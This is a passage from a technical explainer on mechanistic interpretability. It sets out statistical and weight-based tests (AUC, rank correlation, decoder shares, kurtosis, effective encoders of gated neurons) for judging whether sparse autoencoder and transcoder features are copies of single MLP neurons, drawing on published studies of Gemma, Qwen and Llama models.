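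Top examples can reveal a thresholded copy, because applying a threshold to a neuron leaves its top examples unchanged. The base64 feature is unlikely to be a thresholded copy of neuron 470, even though their correlation of 0.18 would fit one, because the neuron is active on code and web addresses. That activity is better evidence than the correlation. Templeton and colleagues looked for a resemblance between features and neurons and didn't find one, which is similarly useful evidence against copies.

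But this check only works if the researcher looks at the right neuron, and a threshold can also make the search return the wrong one. Suppose a feature is a thresholded copy of neuron A, with a correlation of 0.11. Neuron B responds to eleven concepts, including the feature's, and is otherwise inactive. Its correlation with the feature is about 0.30, so the search returns neuron B. The researcher finds ten unrelated concepts among neuron B's examples and concludes that the feature is new, without having looked at neuron A.

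### Measures that a threshold does not affect

For an SAE trained on MLP activations, there is a simple remedy. If a feature reads only neuron i, its encoder vector has a single non-zero weight w, and its activation is

f = ReLU(w xᵢ + c)

where xᵢ is the neuron's activation and c combines the biases. If w is positive, f is a monotone function of xᵢ, meaning that it never falls when the neuron's activation rises. Every token on which the feature fires must then have a higher neuron activation than every token on which it is silent.

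The AUC measures this when the neuron's activation is the score used to predict whether the feature fires. For the thresholded copy, the AUC is 1, whether the feature fires on 10% of tokens or 0.1%. It would be slightly lower for a real feature, whose encoder vector also has small weights on other neurons.

A rank correlation adds information about the feature's strength. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the activations' ranks. If the feature is a thresholded copy of the neuron, both rank the tokens where the feature fires in the same order, so Spearman's correlation on those tokens is 1.

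Leaving out the tokens on which the feature is inactive is important, because the feature is zero on all of them while the neuron's activation still varies. In the example with a firing rate of 0.1%, including them would reduce Spearman's correlation from 1 to about 0.05, which is even lower than the Pearson figure. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed Spearman's correlation on active tokens only for this reason.

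Shabalin and Piotrowski's features come from transcoders, for which the monotone argument holds only approximately. When the two terms behind a gated neuron's activation are both large and positive, the activation is close to their product, whereas the matching transcoder feature responds to their sum. A token with the terms 3 and 3 and another with the terms 5 and 1 both have a sum of 6, but the neuron's activation is about 9 on the first and 5 on the second. The neuron and the feature can therefore order tokens differently even when their weights match perfectly. Still, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's activation is usually a good predictor of when its matching feature fires, though not for every pair. The monotone argument gives no guarantee for an SAE on the residual stream, because the encoder's input is a sum that includes contributions from every earlier layer.

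The sign of the activation also matters. A feature that copies only the negative side of a gated neuron fires when the neuron's activation is very low, which gives an AUC near 0. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore report the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC. Copying only one side also weakens the Pearson correlation. If a neuron's activations follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, a feature that copies the positive side perfectly, with no threshold, has a correlation of only 0.82 with the whole neuron. Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit before running the test avoids this.

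However, a high AUC doesn't prove that the feature is a copy of the neuron. If each concept of the eleven-concept neuron described earlier occurs on 0.1% of tokens, the neuron is inactive on nearly 99% of tokens, so it easily separates the feature's concept from almost everything else. Its AUC is 0.995 if ties count as half. Spearman's correlation can also be perfect if the feature follows the neuron's strength within its own concept. Both measures would then make the feature look like a copy of the neuron, even though it captures only one of the neuron's eleven concepts.

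When the Pearson correlation is low and the AUC is high, a researcher can distinguish these two cases by counting how many of the neuron's most active tokens also activate the feature. If the feature fires on 40,000 tokens in the sample, the researcher can compare them with the 40,000 tokens on which the neuron is most active. All of them match if the feature is a thresholded copy that keeps only the top of the neuron's range, but only about one in eleven matches if the feature picks out one of the neuron's eleven equally strong concepts.

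### How often a matching feature fires

The thresholded copy matters in practice because real features fire less often than the neurons they resemble. The ratio of about a third mentioned earlier comes from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where the median was 0.34 for what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features. These are learned features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the weights of the same neuron.

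This ratio depends on what counts as firing, since a gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as firing when it was among the 32 most active in the layer. The layer has 10,240 neurons, so the average neuron fires on about 0.3% of tokens, and a feature that fires a third as often would be active on 0.1% of tokens or less. In the exponential example, a copy with this firing rate would have a Pearson correlation of 0.18 or less. Actual rates vary widely, but a close match can clearly have a low correlation.

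Shabalin and Piotrowski take the ratio to show that a feature fires on a subset of the contexts that activate its neuron. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because it compares two totals, not the tokens behind them. They also ranked the matching neurons by activation within the layer. When a neuron feature was the most active feature on a token, its neuron had a median rank of about 12. When it was the 32nd most active, the median rank was about 250. That still placed the neuron among the most active 3% in the layer, but it would not have counted as firing. A feature therefore behaves most like a neuron with a sharp threshold when it is strongly active. At weaker activations, it also fires on some tokens where its neuron is not especially prominent.

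### Neurons that resemble one another

High correlations can mislead too, because a model may have several neurons that respond to the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates in GPT2 models, including 105 neurons for the token that marks the beginning of a text and groups of neurons for the same word. Very few had duplicate weights. The neurons may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rarer ones. Or each may give a slightly noisy estimate of the same thing, and the model may combine these estimates into a better one.

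Suppose three neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise whose variance is a quarter of the signal's. A feature that averages the three has a correlation of 0.93 with each of them. It would look like a copy of whichever neuron had the highest measured correlation, although it is a mix of all three and less noisy than any of them. It is hard to tell from activations alone which neurons such a feature depends on, but its weights can show this directly.

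## Reading the decoder weights across neurons

For an SAE trained on MLP activations, each entry of a feature's decoder vector corresponds to one neuron. The entry is how much the feature adds to that neuron's reconstructed activation per unit of the feature's activation. A researcher can therefore look for a dominant neuron without running the model on any text. This also works for a feature that copies a neuron only above a threshold, because its decoder vector is the same as that of an exact copy.

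### From entries to shares

Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. The axis of neuron i is the vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For two vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is simply the dot product:

cos(d, eᵢ) = d · eᵢ = dᵢ

When a decoder vector has length 1, each entry is the feature's cosine similarity with one neuron, and the square of the entry is that neuron's share of the vector's squared length. In the three-neuron example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with neuron 1 and 0.8 with neuron 3, so their shares are 36% and 64%. If a decoder vector has some other length, the researcher first divides it by that length.

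Some studies set their thresholds as cosines and others as shares, so it helps to convert between them.

| Cosine with the neuron | Neuron's share of the vector | Left for all other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.59 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% |

Even when a feature's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.7 with one neuron, slightly more than half of its squared norm lies on other neurons. A second neuron could even have the same cosine with the feature. That becomes impossible above about 0.71, because the first neuron then accounts for more than half of the squared norm.

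### The entries of the Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues found that 27 of the 512 entries in the Arabic script feature's decoder vector have a magnitude of at least 0.1. The three entries with the largest magnitudes are all negative.

A random direction gives a baseline for the count. The entries of a random vector of length 1 in 512 dimensions approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512, or 0.044. An entry of 0.1 is about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, and about 2.4% of normally distributed values are at least that far away. A random vector would have about 12 such entries, give or take three or four, and its largest entry would typically be about 0.14. The Arabic feature has more than twice as many such entries, so its weights are more concentrated on some neurons than would be expected by chance.

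The published figures also limit how closely the feature can match any one neuron. Let p be the largest positive entry. Three negative entries are at least as large in size, and another 23 entries are at least 0.1. Since all the squares add up to 1,

4p² + 23 × 0.01 ≤ 1

and p can be at most 0.44. A copy of a ReLU neuron needs a positive entry close to 1, because the neuron's activation is never negative. No neuron comes near that here, since even the largest positive share is at most 19%.

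Ranking the entries without looking at their sizes is less informative, because every vector has a largest entry, even if that entry is small. For example, the DNA feature's largest entry belongs to neuron 227, whose top examples contain no DNA.

### What a negative entry means

A negative entry lowers a neuron's reconstructed activation whenever the feature is active. A ReLU neuron can have a negative entry even though its activation cannot go below zero, because the reconstruction also adds the constant vector b and the contributions of any other active features.

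Suppose a neuron is usually active at 0.5 on English text, and b contains 0.5 for that neuron. If the neuron is silent on Arabic text, an Arabic feature with an activation of 5 and an entry of −0.1 brings the reconstruction down to 0. The negative entry means that the neuron is less active than usual on Arabic text. Alternatively, the entry may correct for another feature. If a general feature for foreign languages adds 2 to a neuron that doesn't respond to Arabic, the Arabic feature has to subtract that 2. We can't tell from the signs alone which explanation applies.

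In gated MLP layers, a negative entry may also mean that the feature represents the negative side of a neuron, so a researcher should look at the size of the largest entry and then at its sign.

### A count over a whole dictionary

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to check, so it may not be typical. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda measured the spread of the decoder weights across a whole dictionary. He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and the GELU activation function, a smooth variant of the ReLU. His SAE had 16,384 features, eight per neuron. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 92% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides.

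About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda left these out because they seemed uninterpretable and contributed little to the reconstruction. For each of the roughly 6,500 remaining features, he calculated the top neuron's share and the combined share of the next nine. He then grouped the features using cut-offs that roughly followed the clusters in a scatter plot.

| Group | Rule | Result |
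|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Top neuron above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| Roughly ten neurons | Everything else | 4.0% |
| Dense | Top ten neurons together below 35% | 92.1% |

Nanda had expected many more features to depend on a few neurons, since only a few neurons fire strongly on any given input. He counted about 250 features in the one-neuron group, so at most about one neuron in eight had such a feature. One example, a feature for headlines and title case, consisted mostly of a single neuron and raised the probability of tokens that begin with a capital letter.

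The boundaries between the groups are crude. A feature with 36% of its squared weight on one neuron and the rest spread thinly over the layer counts as a one-neuron feature, although its cosine with that neuron is only 0.6. A feature with 85% on one neuron and 12% on the next nine has a cosine of 0.92 with the first neuron but falls into the group of roughly ten. The safest approach is to combine the two smaller groups and conclude that at most 7.9% of the features have a cosine above 0.59 with any neuron.

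The dense group is also broad. In a random vector with 2,048 entries, the ten largest would have a combined share of about 5%. A feature whose top ten neurons have a share of 30%, six times as much, still counts as dense under Nanda's rule. Dense features can also be meaningful. Six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, including some dense ones. He didn't study whether features with a few large entries are easier to interpret in general.

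### Kurtosis and the neuron axes

Nanda also used a measure that needs no cut-off. The excess kurtosis of a set of numbers is large when a few of them are much further from the average than the rest. For the n entries of a decoder vector, with average m, it is

[ average of (dᵢ − m)⁴ ] / [ average of (dᵢ − m)² ]² − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution. When the length is 1 and m is close to zero, the formula reduces to approximately n Σ dᵢ⁴ − 3, where Σ dᵢ⁴ is the sum of the squared shares. With 2,048 neurons, a copy of one neuron scores about 2,000, while a feature spread evenly over several neurons scores about 200 for ten neurons and less than 20 for a hundred.

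Rotating the axes at random would mix all the entries together, so they would look approximately normal, with an excess kurtosis near zero. A clearly positive value therefore shows that the neuron axes are special for that feature. Nanda found positive values for almost all the features he counted, with a maximum of about 1,700. By the simplified formula, a score that high requires a cosine of more than 0.9 with a single neuron, so at least one feature was very close to a copy of that neuron.

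This finding is compatible with 92% of the features being dense. Suppose one neuron has a share of 5% and the other 95% looks random. The top ten neurons then have a combined share of only about 10%, so the feature counts as dense, but its excess kurtosis is about 5. Most features seem to be roughly like this, with weight spread over much of the layer and some neurons standing out.

One likely reason is that the nonlinear function makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is also why they needed far fewer units with MLP activations than with MLP outputs.

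However, you can't tell from high kurtosis what caused it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) cite evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in practice, though in theory they shouldn't. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each coordinate separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, measures the effect with excess kurtosis and reaches the same explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE with Adam, so some of the kurtosis in a decoder could in principle come from the SAE's own training. Comparing the decoder with a normal distribution, as Nanda did, doesn't distinguish that part from the rest.

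### How a feature could use many neurons

Nanda wrote that he could picture how a model computes something with one neuron or a handful, but not with a dense combination. The difficulty is that if a feature changes each of 100 neurons only slightly, each neuron's nonlinear function responds almost linearly, and a linear response adds nothing that wasn't already available from the layer's input.

*Some additional SAE thoughts*, a post by a researcher who worked on an early SAE paper, suggests that a larger input can make up for spreading a direction across many neurons. If a direction has an entry of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, moving the input one unit along it changes each neuron by only 0.1, and the GELU curve is nearly straight over that range. Moving it ten units changes each neuron by 1, which is enough to restore the bend a single neuron would produce. The input must therefore grow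 by a factor of √100 = 10, the square root of the number of neurons, rather than 100. Larger inputs also interfere more with one another, so the layer can handle fewer such features at a time.

The signs of the entries matter for this mechanism. With ReLU neurons and 100 positive entries, an input of size s along the direction produces an output of s along the same direction if s is positive and 0 if it is negative. With 50 positive and 50 negative entries of the same size, half of the neurons respond when s is positive and the other half when it is negative, so the output is always s/2, which is linear in s. The post concludes that useful input directions should lean heavily towards one sign.

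This argument is consistent with the negative entries in the Arabic feature, because those entries describe activations after the nonlinear function, while the argument concerns the direction that enters it. The argument shows that a model could use a widely spread feature, but it doesn't establish whether a given SAE feature has so many weights for this reason.

### Spread that may come from training

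Nanda could not rule out that the real features are much sparser and the SAE learns them very noisily. Small errors add up in a wide layer. Suppose the correct vector has a 1 for one neuron and zeros elsewhere, and training adds a random error of about 0.03 to each of 2,048 entries. The squared errors sum to about 1.8, so the neuron's share of the vector's squared length falls to 1/(1 + 1.8), or about 36%. A slightly larger error would put a one-neuron feature in the dense group.

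Later work on transcoders suggests that this worry is justified for some training methods. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's encoder vector after training with its random starting value. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token, the median cosine was 0.48 for features that didn't match a neuron and close to zero for those that did. Many of the features that didn't match a neuron had therefore kept part of their original random direction, while the neuron-like features had generally kept almost none of it. In a transcoder that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, however, most of the features still in use had moved far from their starting vectors, whether or not they matched a neuron.

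Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the encoder vectors at the neurons' input weights, with a little noise, instead of at random. The proportion of features whose decoder vector had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 12% to 93%. In a comparison of such transcoders, the unexplained part of the layer's output rose only from 19.5% to 20.9%, and the model's predictions were slightly closer to the original. A dictionary can thus put much more weight on individual neurons and be almost as accurate. A cosine of 0.5 is a loose match, with a share of only 25%, and these were transcoders rather than SAEs on MLP activations. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that dense weights simply reflect the model.

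### Directions that the model ignores

Some of the spread may have no effect on the model. In Nanda's model, the output weights turn 2,048 neuron activations into a vector of 512 numbers, so they map at least 1,536 dimensions, or 75%, to zero.

The lost dimensions are combinations of neurons whose effects cancel, so losing them doesn't mean that 75% of the neurons are useless. For example, suppose neurons 2 and 3 have identical output weights. A feature with the decoder vector (0.8, 0.42, −0.42) appears to involve three neurons, with shares of about 64%, 18% and 18%. But its contributions through neurons 2 and 3 cancel, so it affects the layer's output exactly as neuron 1 alone would at 0.8 of the strength.

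The SAE still has to reconstruct these combinations, because its training error counts all the activations equally. A random direction would have about 75% of its squared length in the ignored dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Nanda found that a significant fraction of each feature's encoder and decoder weights also lay in those dimensions, but that this fraction varied much more between features than it would for random directions. The output weights therefore affect which directions the SAE learns, though they don't keep the features out of the ignored dimensions.

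He suggested training on the MLP output instead, which would also make the SAE four times smaller in his model. That would remove the ignored dimensions, but also the one-to-one link between entries and neurons that makes this test easy.

### Why Nanda used the decoder

An SAE feature also has an encoder vector, which can differ considerably from its decoder vector. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5.

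He used the decoder because he expected it to lie closer to the direction in which the model represents the feature. The encoder has to detect the feature without responding to others that overlap with it. Suppose feature 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector of (1, 0) for feature 1 would also respond to feature 2, with a strength of 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) still responds to feature 1 with a strength of 1 but doesn't respond to feature 2, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Feature 1 therefore looks like a pure copy of neuron 1 in the decoder, even though its encoder also depends on neuron 2.

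Some early SAEs used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. But *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that this worked poorly on MLP layers, where many features never fired, and that separate matrices kept more features in use. With separate weights, a dominant decoder entry shows what a feature contributes but not what makes it fire, so a stricter test also compares the feature's input side with the neuron's.

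Nanda also reported a mistake in his training code, which failed to keep the decoder vectors at length 1. His shares are fractions of each vector's total, so the length doesn't distort them. The mistake may still have affected which features the SAE learned, because a feature with a long decoder vector can have a small activation, which reduces its sparsity penalty.

### What larger models have added

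The counts for the Arabic feature and for Nanda's dictionary come from SAEs trained on one-layer models in 2023. Later studies of larger models also found that most dictionary entries are not close to a single neuron. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that most transcoder features had no similar counterpart among the neurons of the layer. They doubted that this counted in the dictionary's favour, and suggested that the features might be artefacts of the transcoder. On tests of whether a few units can detect a given concept, average accuracy was 87.9% for SAE features and 87.6% for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and 84.6% and 82.7% in Gemma 2 2B.

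Counting dictionary entries also understates how much of an SAE's activity comes from features that resemble neurons, because these features fire more often than the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs on the MLP output of a layer in Gemma 3 4B and compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the neurons' write directions. In only 4.4% of features did both vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron, but these features accounted for 19.2% of all feature activations. In the later layers of many transcoders, such features accounted for around half of activations. Nanda's 3.9% is a share of the dictionary, so it doesn't show how much of his SAE's activity came from one-neuron features.

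The evidence is better for features that combine a few neurons. For the word "red" in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski rebuilt the decoder vectors of two transcoder features from neurons' write directions. They added one neuron at a time, each time choosing the one that best fit what was still missing. Going from one neuron to four raised the cosine from 0.73 to 0.85 for the first feature and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the second. A random direction in that space would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with its best mixture of four neurons, so the fit is far better than chance. Four neurons explain 72% of the first vector and 61% of the second, compared with 53% and 34% for one neuron, but more than a quarter of each vector remains unexplained.

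Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features from limited sets of neurons on purpose. They collected the MLP activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, with one entry per neuron, and Y contains the strength of each feature on each token. The strengths can't be negative, but the entries of Z can, because neurons in current models can take positive or negative values. During training, the method keeps only the largest entries in each feature, a fixed percentage of the total, and sets the others to zero.

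In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, more than three quarters of the resulting features responded more strongly to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. The features also steered the models' text towards a concept better than publicly available SAEs did. Features for related concepts overlapped systematically. For example, the features for the days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had its own neurons.

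This shows that interpretable features don't need weights on the whole layer, but not that the small weights in an ordinary SAE are noise, since Shafran and colleagues imposed the limit themselves. A sparse feature can also still combine many neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature that used 1% of a layer's neurons would combine 143, far more than the ten in Nanda's middle group.

Features that really depend on dozens or hundreds of neurons are the hardest to assess. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to understand such combinations, and they are unsure whether the original model represents all the extra concepts that transcoders find.

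## Matching both the input and output weights of a neuron

A researcher can compare a transcoder feature's encoder vector with a neuron's input weights, and the feature's decoder vector with the neuron's output weights. The decoder vector can't be read neuron by neuron because it lies in the space of the MLP layer's output.

A feature is a copy of a neuron only if its encoder vector matches that neuron's input weights and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's output weights. Suppose a feature's encoder vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the input weights of neuron 3, and its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the output weights of neuron 7. The feature fires when neuron 3 does but has the effect of neuron 7, so it is not a copy of either one.

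The two comparisons also give largely separate evidence. Most neurons write in a different direction from the one they respond to, so a match on the output side doesn't automatically produce a match on the input side. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) measured this in 12 open models. In Llama 3.2 3B, about three quarters of the neurons had an absolute cosine below 0.5 between their write direction and each of their input vectors.

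### A student network that copied neurons

In an early experiment of this kind, a researcher found many features that matched a neuron's output weights closely but its input weights poorly. The neurons came from the second MLP layer of a two-layer model for short children's stories. The researcher trained a wider "student" network to predict the layer's output from its input, with a sparsity penalty on the activations, which makes the student a transcoder in the sense of Dunefsky and colleagues. The student had 16,384 ReLU units, four for every original neuron.

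For 29% of the student's features, the decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the output weights of some neuron. That is about 4,750 features, or roughly one per neuron for the 4,096 neurons. The researcher called these features neuron simulators, but their encoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the input weights of the closest neuron.

The researcher also plotted the first 100 features and found that the encoder and decoder vectors of a simulator pointed to the same neuron. A cosine of 0.15 is clearly above chance for a neuron already identified from the decoder vector, because a random direction's cosine with one particular neuron is typically only about 0.03. Without that match, 0.15 would mean little, since a random direction in the model's 1,024-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.13 with the closest of 4,096 neurons.

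The researcher plotted activations for only one pair, a simulator and its neuron, and their correlation was 0.989. The correlation can be this high even when the cosine is low, if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the neuron has the input weights (0.6, 0.8) and the feature has the encoder vector (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular. If the first input coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second only 0.1, both weighted sums depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, and their correlation is above 0.999. Training would constrain the second weight only weakly, because it barely affects the output.

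The researcher suggested a different but compatible explanation. A neuron fires on a wide variety of inputs but always writes in one direction, so a student should learn the output side sooner than the input side. To test this, the researcher trained a student with a single neuron to copy another single neuron, using normally distributed inputs with 1,000 dimensions. The decoder vector converged quickly, while the encoder vector's cosine stayed around 0.3. This training limited the decoder vector's length. Without that limit, the encoder's cosine eventually reached 1, but much more slowly. The results also depended on the learning rate and the number of input dimensions.

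This toy test supports the claim about speed, but it can't explain the correlation of 0.989. If all the input coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between two weighted sums equals the cosine between their weights, so a cosine of 0.3 would give a correlation of only 0.3. The real input coordinates must have been strongly correlated or varied by very different amounts.

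The experiment suggests that the two-sided test can produce false negatives. Requiring a cosine of 0.7 on both sides would have rejected essentially all of the simulators, including the one whose activations were almost identical to its neuron's. They would all have passed a test of the decoder alone.

The simulators were not very useful features. The researcher inspected the first 50 units of the student and of an SAE for the same model, scoring each from 0 to 4 on how well a single rule explained its top examples. The simulators averaged 1.2, compared with 2.8 for the student's other features and 3.2 for the SAE's features. The number of simulators depended on how the student was trained. With GELU instead of ReLU, 70% of the student's features were simulators and most of the rest hardly ever fired. Another researcher trained similar students for a four-layer story model and found that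 the near-copies almost disappeared under a strong sparsity penalty, although those students still preserved 81% to 96% of each layer's contribution to prediction.

### What a gated neuron responds to

In the story model, each neuron has one vector of input weights. Neurons in the gated layers of most current open models have two, so a researcher first has to work out which direction an encoder vector should match. Shabalin and Piotrowski write the activation of a gated neuron as

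a = σ(g) u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two input vectors, and σ is a smooth function such as GELU. σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. The layer then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is the neuron's write direction.

A strong activation requires a large positive g, but u can have either sign. With g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is about 12, so the neuron adds about 12 times its write direction. With g = 4 and u = −3, it subtracts the same amount. The neuron has opposite effects for two kinds of input. A transcoder feature can't do both because its activation is never negative, so an exact copy of the neuron would take two features. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

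They found that both signs were about equally common among strong activations in Gemma 3 4B. Gerstner and Schütze looked closely at individual neurons in OLMo 7B, another open model, and often found that one sign was much stronger and easier to interpret than the other. So some neurons may have only one side worth copying.

The next step is to find the input direction for each sign. When g is large, a is approximately g × u, and the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest is the gradient

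∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are both positive and similar in size, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. If u is negative and similar in magnitude to g, it points along w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders. When a is negative, moving along the gradient brings a closer to zero, so a feature that copies the neuron's negative activations should have an encoder vector in the opposite direction, along w_gate − w_up, and a decoder vector along −w_down.

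The effective encoders remain a fair approximation when g and u differ in size. If g = 5 and u = 1, the gradient is w_gate + 5 w_up. For perpendicular input vectors of equal length, its cosine with w_up + w_gate is still 0.83. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average gradient over strong activations was close to the sum or the difference of w_up and w_gate.

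The same two directions follow from the algebra in Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They study layers without the function σ, in which a neuron's activation is exactly g × u. This product can be split into two squares:

g u = ¼ (g + u)² − ¼ (g − u)²

The activation therefore depends on x only through its dot products with the sum and the difference of the input vectors. Without σ, an input and its opposite also give the same activation, as with g = u = 3 and g = u = −3. In a standard gated layer, σ(−3) is close to zero, which nearly removes the response to the opposite input and leaves a single input direction for each sign of the activation.

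For this picture to hold, the two input vectors should be roughly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found that this was true of most neurons in all 12 models, though almost every layer had outliers. One neuron in OLMo 7B had input vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.72.

A neuron's two input vectors can be perpendicular and still check for related things, because both can be similar to a third vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It can make a neuron more precise, since a neuron with these input vectors has a strong positive activation only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane, whereas a neuron with two identical input vectors would respond across half of it. In OLMo 7B, both input vectors of one neuron check whether the model is already predicting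 the word "well", as it might after "Oh".

Other neurons combine different conditions. One neuron in the same model promotes "when" if the model doesn't yet predict "when" but does predict words about time. A matching transcoder feature responds to the sum of the two terms, not their product, so it can fire on tokens where only one condition holds and the neuron is inactive. With g = 0 and u = 6, for example, the sum is 6 but the neuron's activation is 0.

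The effective encoders also leave out activity at slightly negative values of g, where σ is slightly negative and reverses the sign of the activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that negative g is uncommon among strong activations. It can still matter. For example, Gerstner and Schütze show that a neuron that usually suppresses "again" reinforces it in some contexts where the word is plausible, such as after "once".

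### From a plot to a threshold

A feature is a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a high enough cosine similarity with one of a neuron's effective encoders, and its decoder vector with the same neuron's write direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the cut-off by plotting each feature's decoder cosine against its encoder cosine, both for the best-matching neuron.

In most of the transcoders, the points form a tight cluster with high cosines on both sides and a broad cloud at lower values. In Gemma 3 4B, the cluster appears about halfway through the model and becomes sharper in later layers. A cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7 on both sides usually separates the two groups, although the best cut-off varied from 0.6 to 0.9.

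The gap between the groups is better evidence than any particular cut-off. If the cosines were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a "neuron feature" would be an arbitrary category. The gap is less clear in transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token. They have more features that almost qualify, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't count these separately.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly loose match, especially on the encoder side. If a neuron's two input vectors, w_gate and w_up, are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of 0.71 with their sum. A feature whose encoder vector matches only w_gate would therefore pass a threshold of 0.7, even though w_gate is half of what determines the neuron's activation. For the same reason, comparing encoder vectors with w_up alone would give a perfect copy of the neuron a cosine of only 0.71.

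These thresholds are nevertheless far above chance. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, gives a limit on how well a random direction in d dimensions can match the best of p fixed directions. When p and d are large, the highest cosine, ignoring its sign, is almost certain to be no more than about

√(1 − p^(−2/(d − 1)))

The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions. The formula gives 0.085 for the write directions of the 10,240 neurons in a layer and 0.088 for their 20,480 effective encoders. A random feature would thus have a best match of about 0.09 on either side, usually with a different neuron on each.

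The limit holds for any arrangement of the neurons' directions, but it assumes that the feature is equally likely to point in any direction. Trained features don't meet this assumption, because a layer's inputs and outputs tend to vary mostly within a smaller part of the space. If all the neurons and features lay in the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give 0.41, which is much higher than 0.09 but still below 0.6.

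Both vectors also have to be in the same coordinates. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP layer's output and rescales each coordinate before adding the result to the residual stream, and Google's open transcoders for Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) predict the rescaled output. Suppose a neuron writes (1, 1) and the model multiplies the two coordinates by 1 and 4. A feature that copied the neuron perfectly would have the decoder vector (1, 4), whose cosine with (1, 1) is only 0.86. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore recommend dividing out the rescaling before comparing the vectors.

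### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the test to 13 open transcoders, with a threshold of 0.7 for both input and output weights. They averaged the results separately over the first and second halves of each model's layers. In the table, "sparse" and "dense" refer to two versions of the Gemma transcoders for the same model, with roughly 45 and 150 features active per token, respectively.

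| Model | Share of features, early layers | Share of features, late layers | Share of activations, early layers | Share of activations, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse | 2.1% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, dense | 4.9% | 6.7% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparse | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, dense | 6.7% | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sparse | 2.5% | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
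| Gemma 3 27B, sparse | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.5% | 7.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features make up less than 12% of the dictionary in the late layers of ten of the transcoders. Their share of activations there is much larger, between 43% and 59% in nine of them. They account for most late-layer activations in seven transcoders, just over half of those in the table.

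The gap between the two percentages comes from how often the features fire. If neuron features are a share s of the dictionary and fire r times as often as the rest on average, their share of activations is

rs / (rs + 1 − s)

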